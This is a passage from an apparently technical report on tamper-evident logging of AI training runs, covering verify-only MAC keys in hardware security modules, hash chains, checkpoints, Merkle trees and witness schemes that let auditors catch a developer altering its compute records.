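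1. no other copy of the key exists outside the two HSMs;
2. whoever created the key kept no copy;
3. the auditor's HSM enforces the verify-only restriction;
4. nobody can export the key from the auditor's HSM and import it again with wider permissions;
5. only the developer can use the HSM that holds the generating key.

The reply is that making a valid tag takes the key or an extremely lucky guess. If the key exists only in the two HSMs, and the auditor's HSM never gives out tags, then the tag came from the developer's HSM. If only the developer can use that HSM, the developer made the tag.

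With an ordinary shared key, the developer could point out that the auditor had the key too. With a verify-only key, the developer has to claim that one of the five conditions failed, and the other side can prepare evidence on each condition before any dispute begins.

### Showing that the conditions hold

The usual way to rule out stray copies of a key is a key ceremony, in which people follow a written script to create the key in front of witnesses. The companies that vouch for websites' public keys hold such ceremonies for their most important keys.

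For the training log, the witnesses would check the serial number and firmware version of each HSM against the manufacturer's records. The developer's HSM would generate the key from its own random numbers, so nobody could choose it in advance. It would then send a verify-only copy to the auditor's HSM, and the participants would erase the transport key that protected the copy in transit. Someone both sides trust should run the ceremony.

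A ceremony can show that nobody had an opportunity to copy the key, as long as the HSMs work as described, but it cannot prove that no other copy exists. If someone had brought the key to the ceremony on a memory stick, no later precaution would rule out other copies.

Backups complicate this, because companies normally back up the keys in an HSM in case the device fails. A backup that stays under the developer's control only slightly weakens the regulator's argument, since any tag made with it still comes from the developer. A backup held by a cloud company adds another party that could have made the tag. Any backup of the auditor's copy must have the same verify-only restriction as the original.

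Certification is the main evidence that an HSM enforces its restrictions. Independent laboratories test HSMs against published standards such as FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. A certificate covers a particular model and firmware version, but does not show how the auditor's key is configured. The parties should ask whether the laboratory tested the restriction on MAC keys, since the payment card industry's rules concentrate on PINs.

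At the ceremony, they can try to create a tag with the new key on the auditor's HSM and check that the command fails. This tests only one of the HSM's many commands. Researchers have published ways around the key-usage restrictions in several commercial HSMs, so the firmware version also matters.

The auditor can use device attestation to show that the key cannot leave the HSM and come back with wider permissions. Some HSMs can use a private key installed by the manufacturer to sign a statement about another key, for example that it may only verify and that nobody may export it. The auditor could obtain one statement at the ceremony and another when a dispute starts. The second would be weaker evidence if the auditor had replaced the firmware in between. An attestation is itself a digital signature, so anyone who relies on it already trusts public-key cryptography as well as the manufacturer.

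Arms-control inspectors also check equipment separately from data. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) describes two related sets of measures that the field calls "authentication". The first gives confidence that the monitoring hardware and software report accurately. The second gives assurance that the data came from the specified equipment, within the right time window, and was not altered afterwards. A certificate and an attestation provide the first kind of confidence for the HSM, but not for the software that counts the accelerators.

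The developer's side needs protection too. An intruder who broke into the developer's logging server could make its HSM tag a false record without learning the key. The tag would be valid, but the developer could truthfully deny writing the record.

Dual control makes this harder by requiring two people for sensitive operations. Two employees could approve each of the 90 daily records by hand, or only changes to the list of programs that may request tags. The HSM's access log would then show which program requested the tag for day 41.

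But the developer controls that access log, and it could leave access to its HSM loose so that it can blame an intruder in a later dispute. The auditor can discourage this by having the developer state in writing, at the start, who may use the HSM, and by having it accept responsibility for whatever the HSM tags until the developer reports a breach.

### Could the auditor guess a tag?

An auditor who wanted to forge a record could do so without breaking into anything. It could write a false record, submit it to its own HSM with a guessed tag, and keep guessing until the HSM accepted. For a tag of n bits, the chance of success after q checks is at most about:

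q/2ⁿ + ε

Here ε is the chance of exploiting a weakness in the MAC itself, which is negligible for HMAC with SHA-256 as far as anyone knows.

Older banking standards often used 32-bit tags. There are about 4.3 billion of those, so an auditor whose HSM performed 10,000 checks a second could try them all on a forged record in about five days, and would find the valid one in half that time on average. At the same speed, trying all 64-bit tags would take 58 million years, and trying all 128-bit tags would take about 10²⁷ years.

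Limiting failed checks can make a short tag hard to forge. If the HSM locked itself after 1,000 failures, the auditor's chance of forging a 32-bit tag would be about one in 4.3 million. An honest auditor has only 90 records to check and should see very few failures.

The strength of a "yes" from the HSM depends on how many bits of the tag it compares. If the auditor could tell it to compare only the first four bytes, a "yes" would be no stronger evidence than a match on a 32-bit tag, even if the developer had attached a full 256-bit one. The HSM should therefore fix the length, and a judge should ask what length it used.

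The formula also assumes that the auditor learns nothing from a rejection except that one guess was wrong. *The Power of Verification Queries in Message Authentication and Authenticated Encryption* (Bellare, Goldreich and Mityagin, 2004) showed that a MAC that resists one attempt at forgery does not always resist many, as cryptographers had previously believed it would. This matters here because a verify-only key gives the auditor as many attempts as the HSM allows.

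A badly designed MAC can leak its key to someone who is only allowed to check tags. Suppose a deliberately flawed checking procedure accepts the correct tag, and also accepts the correct tag followed by a number i whenever bit i of the key is 1. An auditor with one genuine record could submit its tag with each number from 1 to 256 attached, learn a 256-bit key from the answers, and then tag anything it liked. A test that allows only one attempt would miss the flaw, because one attempt reveals at most one bit.

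Bellare and colleagues found that the problem disappears for MACs that meet a stricter standard, called strong unforgeability. Under this standard, an attacker also wins by finding a new valid tag for a record that already has one. The bad design fails this standard because each genuine tag has many valid variants. HMAC meets it, so the simple formula is a fair guide to what an auditor could achieve against HMAC by guessing.

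With a full 256-bit tag, even a trillion checks would give the auditor only about one chance in 10⁶⁵ of guessing a valid tag. A developer that wanted to deny a record would have a much stronger argument if it questioned the custody of the HSM.

### Two records with one tag

The writer of a log can also cheat by preparing two records with the same tag. Suppose the developer considers its logs confidential, so it sends the auditor only the tag each day and keeps the records until September. On 10 February it prepares two versions of the day 41 record, one listing 50,000 accelerators and the other 32,000. If both have the same tag, the developer can choose in September which version to hand over.

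Sending the full record every day would help but not remove the problem. The developer could later produce the other version and say the auditor's copy was false. With long tags, a judge could reason that only someone able to compute with the key could have made such a pair of records, and blame the developer. With 32-bit tags, the developer could answer that the auditor found a matching record by guessing for five days.

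Finding two records that share a tag is far easier than guessing the tag for one particular record, because every pair of records is another chance of a match. About 77,000 random 32-bit tags form roughly three billion pairs, which gives about a 50% chance that at least two tags match.

The developer needs a match between a high version and a low version, which takes slightly more work. It could choose 16 places in each record where either of two wordings is harmless, such as an extra space or a different abbreviation. That gives 65,536 versions of each record and about 4.3 billion pairs, with a 63% chance of at least one match. An HSM that made 10,000 tags a second could tag all of these versions in about 13 seconds.

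The table compares the two kinds of cheating. It assumes that each HSM handles 10,000 tags a second. The last column assumes that the developer has the key in readable form and that each of its 50,000 accelerators can compute a billion tags a second.

| Tag length | Auditor tries every tag | Tags needed for even odds of a match | Developer makes them in its HSM | Developer makes them on its accelerators |
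|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 5 days | 77,000 | 8 seconds | Under a second |
| 64 bits | 58 million years | 5.1 billion | 6 days | Under a second |
| 128 bits | 10²⁷ years | 2.2×10¹⁹ | 69 million years | 5 days |
| 256 bits | 4×10⁶⁵ years | 4×10³⁸ | 10²⁷ years | 2.5×10¹⁷ years |

A 128-bit tag is therefore long enough to stop an auditor from guessing a valid tag, but it might not stop a large AI developer, with its unusual amount of computing power, from preparing two records with the same tag. To prevent this, the developer can keep the generating key in an HSM from its creation, which limits the developer to the HSM's speed, or the parties can use the full 256-bit tag.

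Both the choice of MAC and the length of the tag matter. Cryptographers call a MAC "committing" if even someone who knows the key cannot find two different inputs with the same tag. Ordinary unforgeability does not guarantee this, because it protects only against people who do not know the key.

Bhaumik, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *The Committing Security of MACs with Applications to Generic Composition*, tested a range of standardised MACs for this property. Most of them failed, including CMAC, the cipher-based MAC that the German banking scheme uses. CMAC is a refinement of an older method, CBC-MAC, which splits a record into blocks m₁, m₂ and so on, and encrypts them in a chain:

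yᵢ = E(K, mᵢ ⊕ yᵢ₋₁), starting from y₀ = 0

The last value in the chain is the tag. Someone who knows K can give a second record the same tag T as follows:

1. Write every block of the second record except the last, and compute the chain up to that point.
2. Decrypt T with K, which gives the value that must enter the final encryption.
3. XOR that value with the latest value in the chain. The result is the missing last block.

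This takes a few calculations and always works. CMAC mixes one more secret value into the last block, but anyone who knows K can compute that value too. The only drawback for the cheat is that the last block comes out as 16 bytes of gibberish, which might not look odd in a training log because technical records often contain random identifiers.

HMAC resists this trick because nobody knows how to run its hash function backwards. Bhaumik and colleagues show that, if the hash function behaves like an ideal random function, someone who computes it σ times has a chance of at most 2σ²/2ⁿ of finding two inputs with the same n-bit tag. With 256-bit tags and 2¹⁰⁰ computations, that chance is less than one in 10¹⁶. The developer's accelerators would need about 800 million years to do that many computations at the rate assumed in the table.

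The available repairs to CMAC don't solve this problem. Bhaumik and colleagues altered its final step so that nobody can feasibly find matching tags under two different keys. Their altered version still allows two records to share a tag under one key, which is the case that matters when the developer and the auditor hold the same key. Bhaumik and colleagues left a full repair to future work. Mandal, Nandi and Sinha (2026), in *Committing Security of BBB Secure MACs*, examined a family of newer MACs with stronger protection against forgery. Simple attacks broke some of them, while others held up better, depending on their design.

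With CMAC, the auditor needs a sixth condition, which is that the developer has never had the key in readable form and cannot use its HSM to decrypt with it. Full-length HMAC does not need this condition. A developer and auditor who adopted the German scheme because banks already use it would get the weaker MAC for this purpose.

Matches between different keys matter if the developer gives the auditor one key and the regulator another. With a MAC such as CMAC, the developer could prepare a 32,000 version that passes with the auditor's key and a 50,000 version that passes with the regulator's, with the same tag on both. Bhaumik and colleagues describe a similar fraud in which one electronic package label passes a check under two suppliers' keys. The warehouse's records then show the package arriving under one key and never leaving, so somebody can claim it is lost.

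HMAC prevents this only if all keys have the same fixed length. It pads short keys with zeros, so adding a zero to the end of a short key doesn't change the tags it produces. The parties can avoid this by agreeing on 256-bit keys at the ceremony and rejecting any other length.

### Who would be convinced?

The auditor gains very little from the restriction on its own key. With an ordinary MAC key that it shared only with the developer, the auditor would already know that it had not tagged the record itself. The restriction protects the developer from the auditor, so its value lies in persuading other people. (It also protects the auditor from its own staff, since a dishonest employee with access to the HSM could not use it to invent a record.)

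The auditor still depends on the developer's side, because it needs to know that no third party has the key and that only the developer can use the generating HSM. The auditor already knows that it has not tampered with its own device, so it does not need a laboratory to confirm this.

If a regulator has its own HSM with a verify-only copy of the same key, it can check the tag on the day 41 record that the auditor gives it, so it need not take the auditor's word that the check succeeded. But an auditor that had defeated its own HSM's protections could have forged a tag that the regulator's HSM would also accept, so the regulator still has to trust the auditor's HSM, which it has never held. Each further copy of the key for another agency would add another device that the developer could blame for a forged tag.

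Giving the auditor and the regulator separate keys, and putting two tags on every record, solves this and adds 32 bytes a day. The regulator would then have to trust only its own HSM and the developer's. To forge both tags, the auditor and the regulator would have to collude and also defeat two devices, which could come from two manufacturers, whereas with ordinary shared keys they would only have to collude.

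Sandia's later design for treaty monitoring had the same aim. According to *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, each party had to trust only its own components, and even outsiders could be persuaded that the data were authentic. The verify-only version doesn't quite meet that standard, because the developer has to trust HSMs that other people keep.

A court has no HSM of its own and did not witness the ceremony. An expert could submit the day 41 record to the auditor's HSM and get a "yes", then change 50,000 to 49,999 and get a "no". That would show that the HSM does not accept everything, but it would not show who made the tag.

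The expert might prefer to repeat the check on a new HSM that the auditor has never touched, but cannot move the key there if nobody can export it from the auditor's HSM. Only the developer could issue another copy. Because the developer denies the record, it might refuse, or supply a different key so that genuine records fail the check.

The parties can prevent this at the ceremony by making a spare verify-only copy of the key and leaving it, in a sealed HSM, with someone neutral. To confirm that all the copies match, the developer's HSM can tag a test record and each of the others can check it. The spare would also let someone other than the developer check the tags if the auditor's HSM broke down or erased its keys.

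The judge would then have to use the ceremony minutes, the certificates, the attestations and testimony from the HSMs' custodians to decide whether the five conditions held. A developer that alleges forgery should have to explain how the auditor got a tag from a device that does not output tags, and sometimes it could. If researchers published a flaw in that model of HSM in June, a record that the auditor first presented in September would be open to doubt, but a copy lodged with a neutral party in March would be much harder to dismiss.

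The judge would also have to remember that the regulator's argument shows only which HSM made the tag. It doesn't show whether 50,000 accelerators really ran that day, or when the HSM made the tag, since the developer can rewrite a record and tag it again with its own key.

ISO/IEC (2020), the general standard on non-repudiation from two international standards bodies, similarly cautions that evidence "does not necessarily prove the truth or existence of something", though it can contribute to a proof. The standard covers how to create, store and check evidence, and leaves others to settle disputes. It also requires a clearly defined security policy for the application and its legal environment. For the training log, this policy could list the five conditions, the evidence each side must keep for them, and for how long.

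### Older schemes that relied on trusted devices or people

Verify-only keys belong to an older family of attempts to get the benefits of public-key cryptography from secret keys. Quisquater's *Secret Distribution of Keys for Public-Key Systems* extended ideas that he and Desmedt had presented at a conference in 1986. The extended abstract proposed public-key systems that relied on tamper-proof devices and ordinary secret-key ciphers. RSA, the best-known public-key method of the time, relied instead on a calculation that is easy to perform and very hard to reverse.

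The verify-only key involves the same trade-off. It lets people use fast, well-tested secret-key methods for a job that would otherwise require public-key signatures, but an attacker who opens the device gets the secret key and can forge tags. An attacker can't do this by examining a public key, which is meant to be seen and doesn't contain the private key.

Simmons's *Authentication codes that permit arbitration* relies on a human arbiter to settle disputes, so it needs no special hardware. Unlike HMAC and RSA, these codes remain secure however much computing power the parties have, but the arbiter must be honest. Later codes were meant to tolerate an arbiter who was not fully trustworthy, though the practical constructions turned out to assume a trusted one.

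In the verify-only arrangement, the HSM manufacturer does part of the arbiter's job by giving the two sides different powers before anyone writes a record. Unlike Simmons's arbiter, it does not have to take part in each dispute or learn any of the keys. But it sells HSMs to one or both sides, and a single mistake in its firmware could affect every developer and auditor that uses them.

The international standard for non-repudiation with secret keys, ISO/IEC (2010), also depends on a trusted third party to prevent both false denials and false accusations. That party usually has to be online. A review confirmed the standard in November 2021, and it is still current.

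ISO/IEC calls the basic tool a "secure envelope", which is a record protected with a MAC or something similar. When the envelope is to serve as evidence, the third party both creates it and checks it, with a secret key that nobody else knows. For the training log, the procedure could work like this:

1. The developer sends the day 41 record to the third party, using a key that only the two of them share to show who it is.
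2. The third party adds the developer's name and the time, computes a tag over everything with its own secret key, and returns the result.
3. The developer passes the record and the tag to the auditor.
4. The auditor, or later a judge, sends them to the third party and asks whether the tag is valid.

The auditor never holds a key that could create the evidence, so the developer cannot accuse the auditor of forgery, and no HSM has to withstand an attack by its own owner. Another advantage is that the third party records the time. But the third party can forge anything. It could collude with the regulator to create a record for day 41 that the developer had never seen, or with the developer to replace an inconvenient record with a new one bearing the old date.

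The two approaches would work well together. The developer could keep the generating key, and a neutral custodian could hold the only verify-only copy. The auditor, the regulator and the court would send records to the custodian and get back a yes or no. The custodian could not forge records in the developer's name without defeating its own HSM, which is a clear improvement on a third party that produces the evidence itself. The auditor would no longer have an HSM to take to a laboratory, so the developer would lose its best argument that the records were forged.

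The custodian could still lie about the result of a check. To guard against this, its HSM could sign each answer, which would reintroduce public-key cryptography, or the parties could appoint two custodians with separate keys and compare their answers. Either way, someone would have to keep a working HSM with the right key for as long as anyone might dispute a record, and a dispute about a training run could begin years after the run ended.

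## What makes a log tamper-evident against the company that writes it?

A verify-only key prevents the auditor from creating valid tags, but the developer holds the generating key and can still create them. The developer can therefore change an old record, tag the new version and delete the original, and the new version will pass verification on the auditor's HSM.

Deleting records is even easier, because the developer does not have to use its key. If it deletes the last 40 of the example's 90 daily records, the total falls from 1.56×10^26 operations to 0.86×10^26, below the legal threshold of 10^26. The other 50 tags remain valid, and the dates and running totals still agree, so the log looks like that of a run that ended on 19 February.

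A log is tamper-evident if someone who checks it can detect that past entries have changed, disappeared or moved. At most, cryptography makes tampering detectable. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can prevent the owner of a disk from wiping it.

Much of the research on tamper-evident logs assumes that the attacker is a hacker who breaks into the logging machine. An auditor has to assume that the attacker could be the company that writes the log. Peterson, Burns and colleagues made a similar assumption in *Design and Implementation of Verifiable Audit Trails for a Versioning File System*, which grew out of a 2005 workshop paper. They wrote that "the most likely attacker is the owner of the file system", thinking of companies under investigation and hospitals that might amend a patient's notes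 to hide malpractice. Their design makes the owner give someone else a short summary of its files before it has a reason to cheat.

### Numbers and hash chains

The developer can start by numbering its records, as in IBM's 1989 patent, and including each number in the text it tags. Someone without the key who deletes record 41 then leaves a gap, and cannot renumber the later records to hide it because each would need a new tag. In a log with exactly one record a day, the date can serve as the number.

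A hash chain then ties the records together. Each record gets a chain value, which is the hash of the previous chain value followed by the record:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Mᵢ), starting from h₀ = 0

Here Mᵢ is record i and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The developer tags the chain value instead of the record alone, so the tag for day 41 is HMAC(K, h₄₁). Because h₄₁ depends on each of the first 41 records, its tag covers them all.

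Two different logs cannot end in the same chain value unless somebody has found two inputs with the same hash. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves this by working backwards from the end. For two logs of equal length, the argument is:

1. The final chain values match, so the inputs to the final hash were either identical or a collision.
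2. If they were identical, the last records match, and so do the chain values before them.
3. The same reasoning then applies to the record before, and so on back to the start.
4. The logs differ somewhere, so at some step the inputs must have been a collision.

If the logs have different lengths, their last records have different numbers, so the inputs to the final hash must differ.

None of this stops the developer from changing record 41. It would have to recompute the chain values and tags for days 41 to 90, 50 of each. An HSM that makes 10,000 tags a second could make the 50 tags in five milliseconds.

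### Checkpoints

The rewriting becomes visible if somebody else already holds one of the old chain values. A checkpoint is a short value that summarises the whole log up to a moment, and the developer gives it to an outside party at that moment. (The model's own checkpoints, its saved weights, are unrelated.)

Suppose the developer sends the auditor a checkpoint every evening, containing the number of records and the latest chain value. On 10 February the auditor receives the number 41 and h₄₁. The developer can keep the records confidential until September, when the auditor recomputes the chain from them. If the developer has altered, deleted or reordered any of the first 41 records, the result will not match h₄₁. The auditor would also detect a log that stops at record 50, because later checkpoints cover records 51 to 90.

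The auditor needs no secret key for this comparison, since SHA-256 is public. The MAC is still useful because a tag on the checkpoint helps the auditor show other people that the checkpoint came from the developer. A digital signature could do the same. Each checkpoint needs only one tag, however many records it covers.

Each record should also contain a random number that the developer keeps private until the audit. Training records are predictable, so an auditor with h₄₀ and h₄₁ could otherwise hash a few thousand likely versions of the day 41 record and find the right one.

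The table shows whom each measure would catch. Each column includes the measures to its left, and "outsider" means someone who can edit the files but has no key. The first column assumes the records have no numbers or dates.

| Change to the log | Tags alone | Record numbers | Hash chain | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a record | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider and developer |
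| Deleting from the middle | Nobody | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider and developer |
| Reordering | Nobody | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider and developer |
| Removing the latest records | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Outsider and developer |

The hash chain detects no more of these four changes than the record numbers do. It is useful because it reduces the whole log to one value short enough to hand over every day.

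In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested similar layers by editing or deleting entries at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 actions by AI agents. A hash chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, because no later entry could reveal the break. Grouping the entries into sealed batches exposed that change too. But the simulated attacker left the rest of the log alone. An attacker who also rebuilt the chain and the batches would have gone undetected unless someone elsewhere had a copy of the old values.

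### What can the developer still change?

A developer can rewrite anything logged since the last checkpoint, so the interval between checkpoints matters. The example developer crosses the legal threshold on 27 February (day 58). Suppose it decides that evening, before sending any checkpoint due that day, to hide how much computing it has used.

| Checkpoint interval | Checkpoints in the whole run | Records it can still rewrite | Operations they cover |
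|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1 | 58 | 1.00×10^26 |
| End of each month | 3 | 27 | 4.67×10^25 |
| Every seven days, and at the end | 13 | 2 | 3.46×10^24 |
| Daily | 90 | 1 | 1.73×10^24 |

With daily checkpoints, the developer has already committed to 9.85×10^25 operations by the evening of day 57. To stay below 10^26, it would have to leave almost all of the next 33 days' operations out of the log, by writing false records or none at all. Checkpoints cannot detect this, but they do force the developer to falsify the log during the run, when the auditor could still visit the data centre.

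A developer could also stop sending checkpoints. The parties should therefore agree on a timetable, and the auditor should ask questions as soon as a checkpoint is late. Bindschaedler and colleagues list deliberate delay as a limit of their system and say that somebody has to watch for it. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine writes a closing record, so a log without one is either still being written or incomplete. The example developer would have to send a closing record on 31 March, so it could not easily claim in September that the run had ended on 19 February.

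Checkpoints also have to be audited. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, argue that a writer that knows nobody will audit a checkpoint can tamper freely with the entries that depend on it. They consider frequent auditing part of what makes a log tamper-evident.

The auditor might cheat too. Peterson and colleagues used a chain of MACs, with a key that the auditor chose, and deposited the results with a third party. They acknowledged that the auditor could use the key to create records that looked authentic, but they treated the auditor as trusted and did not try to prevent this. A verify-only key would address the problem.

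### Merkle trees

Recomputing a chain of 90 records is almost instant, but logging readings from all the accelerators every second would add 4.32 billion entries a day. To check one early entry against that evening's checkpoint, an auditor would have to recompute the chain through every entry in between. Even if the developer supplied only a 32-byte hash of each entry, the auditor could need 138 gigabytes of hashes.

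A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The developer hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. The root replaces the chain value in the checkpoint.

To prove that an entry is in the log, the developer supplies the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The auditor combines them level by level and compares the result with the root. For a day's 4.32 billion entries, the proof contains at most 33 hashes, or about one kilobyte. In Crosby and Wallach's tests on a log of 80 million events, a proof took 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

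The auditor must also know that today's log extends yesterday's and does not replace it. Crosby and Wallach's main contribution was a short proof of this, now usually called a consistency proof. Suppose that the auditor has the root for the first three daily records and the root for the first seven. The developer supplies four hashes:

1. the combined hash of days 1 and 2;
2. the hash of day 3;
3. the hash of day 4;
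4. the combined hash of days 5, 6 and 7.

The auditor rebuilds the older root from the hashes for days 1 to 3, and the newer root from all four. If both match, the first three records are the same in both logs. The auditor sees none of the records, so the developer can prove every evening, without revealing anything about the run, that it has rewritten nothing.

After a successful proof, the auditor can discard the older root, but an auditor who might later have to show when the developer committed to a record would keep every root. The auditor can also examine only a random sample of entries. The root also commits the developer to the unexamined entries, so a later check could expose any change to them.

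Crosby and Wallach also let each node in the tree store extra information about the entries below it. The example developer could store the number of operations at every node, so the root would hold the running total. The auditor would then check, along each sampled path, that every node's total was the sum of the two below it. The developer could also use the extra information to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, which would be useful with billions of readings a day.

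Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, or 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures. It could not have kept up with the 50,000 readings a second in the example. But it signed a new checkpoint for every event, and a developer who signed one a minute would avoid most of the signing work.

### Erasing old keys

Another approach tries to protect old records by destroying the key that made their tags. In 1997 Bellare and Yee named the goal forward integrity, meaning that someone who steals today's key still cannot forge yesterday's records. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme works like this, with small changes to fit the training log:

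1. The logging machine starts with a key A₁, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. It tags the chain value for day j with the key Aⱼ.
3. It computes the next key by hashing a fixed label and the current key: Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash" ‖ Aⱼ).
4. It erases Aⱼ.

An intruder who breaks in on the morning of 11 February finds A₄₂. To recover A₄₁, the intruder would have to run the hash function backwards, so they cannot tag a new version of the day 41 record. The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can compute every later key and check every tag.

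The intruder can write anything from day 42 onwards. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge this and say their method is worthwhile only when the logging machine cannot send each entry to a safe place as it is written.

The method does not stop a writer who kept the first key from altering the log. The developer could copy A₁ on 1 January, then in September compute all the later keys with 89 hashes and rewrite the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey hoped to protect logs on machines whose operators might want to alter them, but their guarantee covers only entries written before such a person obtains a key, which the machine's owner can do on the first day.

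An HSM could close this loophole. If the developer's HSM created A₁ internally, made exactly one tag with each key and then erased it, the developer would never have an old key to use and could not tag a second version of the day 41 record, even on 10 February. The auditor's HSM would hold A₁ in verify-only form. This would protect old records without daily checkpoints, but unlike checkpoints, it relies on hardware in the developer's own building and on nobody restoring a January backup of the HSM.

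### A warning about combined tags

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system that records the requests programs make to a Linux operating system and replaces its keys in this way. Zhao and colleagues assume that an intruder leaves traces in the log while breaking in, then tries to remove them after gaining full control.

Some earlier systems stored a readable tag beside each entry, so an intruder could delete the latest entries and present an older tag as the current one. Nitro keeps one running tag in memory, updates it with every entry, and occasionally saves an encrypted copy. The saved copies help the auditor find where the tampering began, but an intruder cannot decrypt them to present one as the current tag.

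Nitro updates its running tag by XORing it with each new entry's tag. This is safe against an intruder who lacks the old keys, but a writer who kept the starting secret could exploit it. Suppose an AI developer used a single 64-bit running tag for its 90 records and had already given it to the auditor. The developer could replace 50,000 with 32,000 in every record and prepare two harmless wordings of each. It would then choose one wording per record so that the 90 new tags combined to give the original value. This means solving 64 simple equations with 90 unknowns, which a laptop can do almost instantly.

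Peterson and colleagues also combined hashes with XOR to reduce the recalculation needed after a small change to a large file. Although the design is meant to resist the file's owner, an owner who knows the key could exploit this XOR structure to alter files of more than about 160 blocks, or 650 kilobytes, without detection. An AI developer's checkpoints should come from an ordinary hash chain or Merkle tree, which does not have this structure.

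### Different logs for different auditors

Even a perfect record of checkpoints does not show that everyone received the same ones. The developer could keep two logs, one listing 50,000 accelerators and the other 32,000, and send the auditor checkpoints from the first and the regulator checkpoints from the second. Each log would be complete and internally consistent, and every tag would be valid. If the auditor and the regulator had separate MAC keys, neither could check the other's tags.

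Kao calls his hash-chain result "non-equivocation", but it shows only that two different logs cannot share a chain value. A writer can still issue two chain values. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither the hash chain nor the sealed batches detected a forked log at any of the ten positions.

The recipients can detect this by comparing their checkpoints. For example, the auditor and the regulator could read each other the first few characters of that day's root over the telephone. A mismatch would show that the developer had given them different logs for the same day, whichever log was true.

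A web browser trusts a website because a company called a certificate authority has vouched for the site's public key, but a careless or dishonest authority can vouch for an impostor. Certificate Transparency addresses this by putting certificates into public logs built as Merkle trees. According to the IETF's draft *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone can monitor the logs for certificates that should not exist. Someone who holds a log's signed promise to include a certificate can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to provide one is evidence against the log.

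Laurie explains in an earlier draft that people can catch a log that shows them different versions by comparing roots and asking for consistency proofs. But they have to exchange roots to do this, and researchers' proposals for browsers and servers to exchange them automatically have seen very little use.

Newer designs use witnesses. A witness is an independent party that checks that each new checkpoint extends the last one it saw from the same log, then keeps or countersigns the new checkpoint. A draft posted with the IETF (2026) applies this to logs whose operator also writes all the entries, as an AI developer would. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, a reader should trust a checkpoint only after enough witnesses have signed it.

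How many witnesses are enough depends on how much the groups of witnesses overlap. Sigsum, a project that runs transparency logs for software signatures, lets each reader set a rule such as "at least k of these ten". Suppose there are four witnesses, and the auditor and regulator each require two. The developer could show one log to two witnesses and a different log to the other two, and all four would sign honestly. A contributor to Sigsum's mailing list raised a similar concern about readers who trust separate sets of witnesses. If each reader instead required four of five witnesses, any two groups of four would share at least three members, so the developer would need three dishonest witnesses to maintain two logs.

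Witnesses would suit AI developers because witnesses see only roots and consistency proofs, not the training records. They can also compare roots without a MAC key or HSM. A university, a standards body and a foreign regulator could act as witnesses without being able to forge anything or learn how large the run was.

Competing developers could also hold each other's checkpoints. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record each other's latest chain values in their own logs. If developers A, B, C and D did this every evening, A could not rewrite its log for day 41 without contradicting the logs of the other three. Each developer that joined would make fraud by A harder, whereas each one given a shared MAC key would be another possible forger.

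### What do recent systems cost?

Tamper-evident logging used to slow busy machines down or lose entries. In seven stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, an earlier system, QuickLog2, lost between 31% and 98% of the log data, while the newer Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2%. Nitro also reduced the load on the processor by a factor of 10 to 25 in the stress tests and 2 to 10 in more ordinary use. Most of the improvement came from redesigning the logging and the cryptography together. When Zhao and colleagues added the same cryptography to an existing fast logger, that logger lost up to 52% of the data.

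Lost log entries matter to an auditor because a gap caused by overload looks much like one caused by deletion, so a dishonest developer could delete entries and blame overload.

A developer could also blame a computer crash for missing records. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that records the decisions of a filter screening requests to an AI system. For each decision, it returns a signed receipt showing whether the record had safely reached the disk. An outside evaluator who collected these receipts during a safety test could later demand the matching records, and the developer could not blame a crash for losing any that the receipts marked as safely on disk.

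That assurance greatly slows a busy system. With four parallel workers, the prototype took 0.14 milliseconds to issue a receipt for a record still in temporary memory, and handled about 27,000 requests a second. Waiting for the disk each time raised the delay to 16 milliseconds and cut the rate to about 240 requests a second. The prototype later gathers the records into Merkle trees and signs the roots, which took 97 milliseconds for 100,000 records. Beshane notes that without outside witnesses, the operator could still show different logs to different people, or drop records before signing the root that would cover them.

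The *Agent Flight Recorder* goes further by publishing its checkpoints on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator can rewrite it. For each action by an AI agent, it records what the agent proposed, which rules and people approved it, what ran and what changed. It hashes the entries into a chain, builds a Merkle tree for every hundred, and combines each tree's root Mₜ with the previous published value:

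Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The blockchain stores only Rₜ and a link to the previous value. Anyone can read them, so the operator cannot give the auditor and the regulator different checkpoints, as long as both know which blockchain account is official. With this layer, Bindschaedler and colleagues detected all ten forks. They still needed the original records, which the blockchain does not store, to check anything in detail.

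The recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per action, and each entry used 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. Publishing checkpoints for 100,000 actions would cost about $6,900 on the main Ethereum blockchain, but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. These cost estimates combine measurements from a test network with assumed prices. At one action a second, the company would have up to 100 seconds to rewrite an entry before the next checkpoint. Reducing that to 10 seconds would raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

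The example developer needs only one checkpoint a day. At the same prices, publishing all 90 would cost about $620 on Ethereum or 21 cents on the cheaper network. Emailing them to the auditor and a few witnesses would cost almost nothing, and the roots and their tags would fit in six kilobytes.

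## Would digital signatures do the job better?

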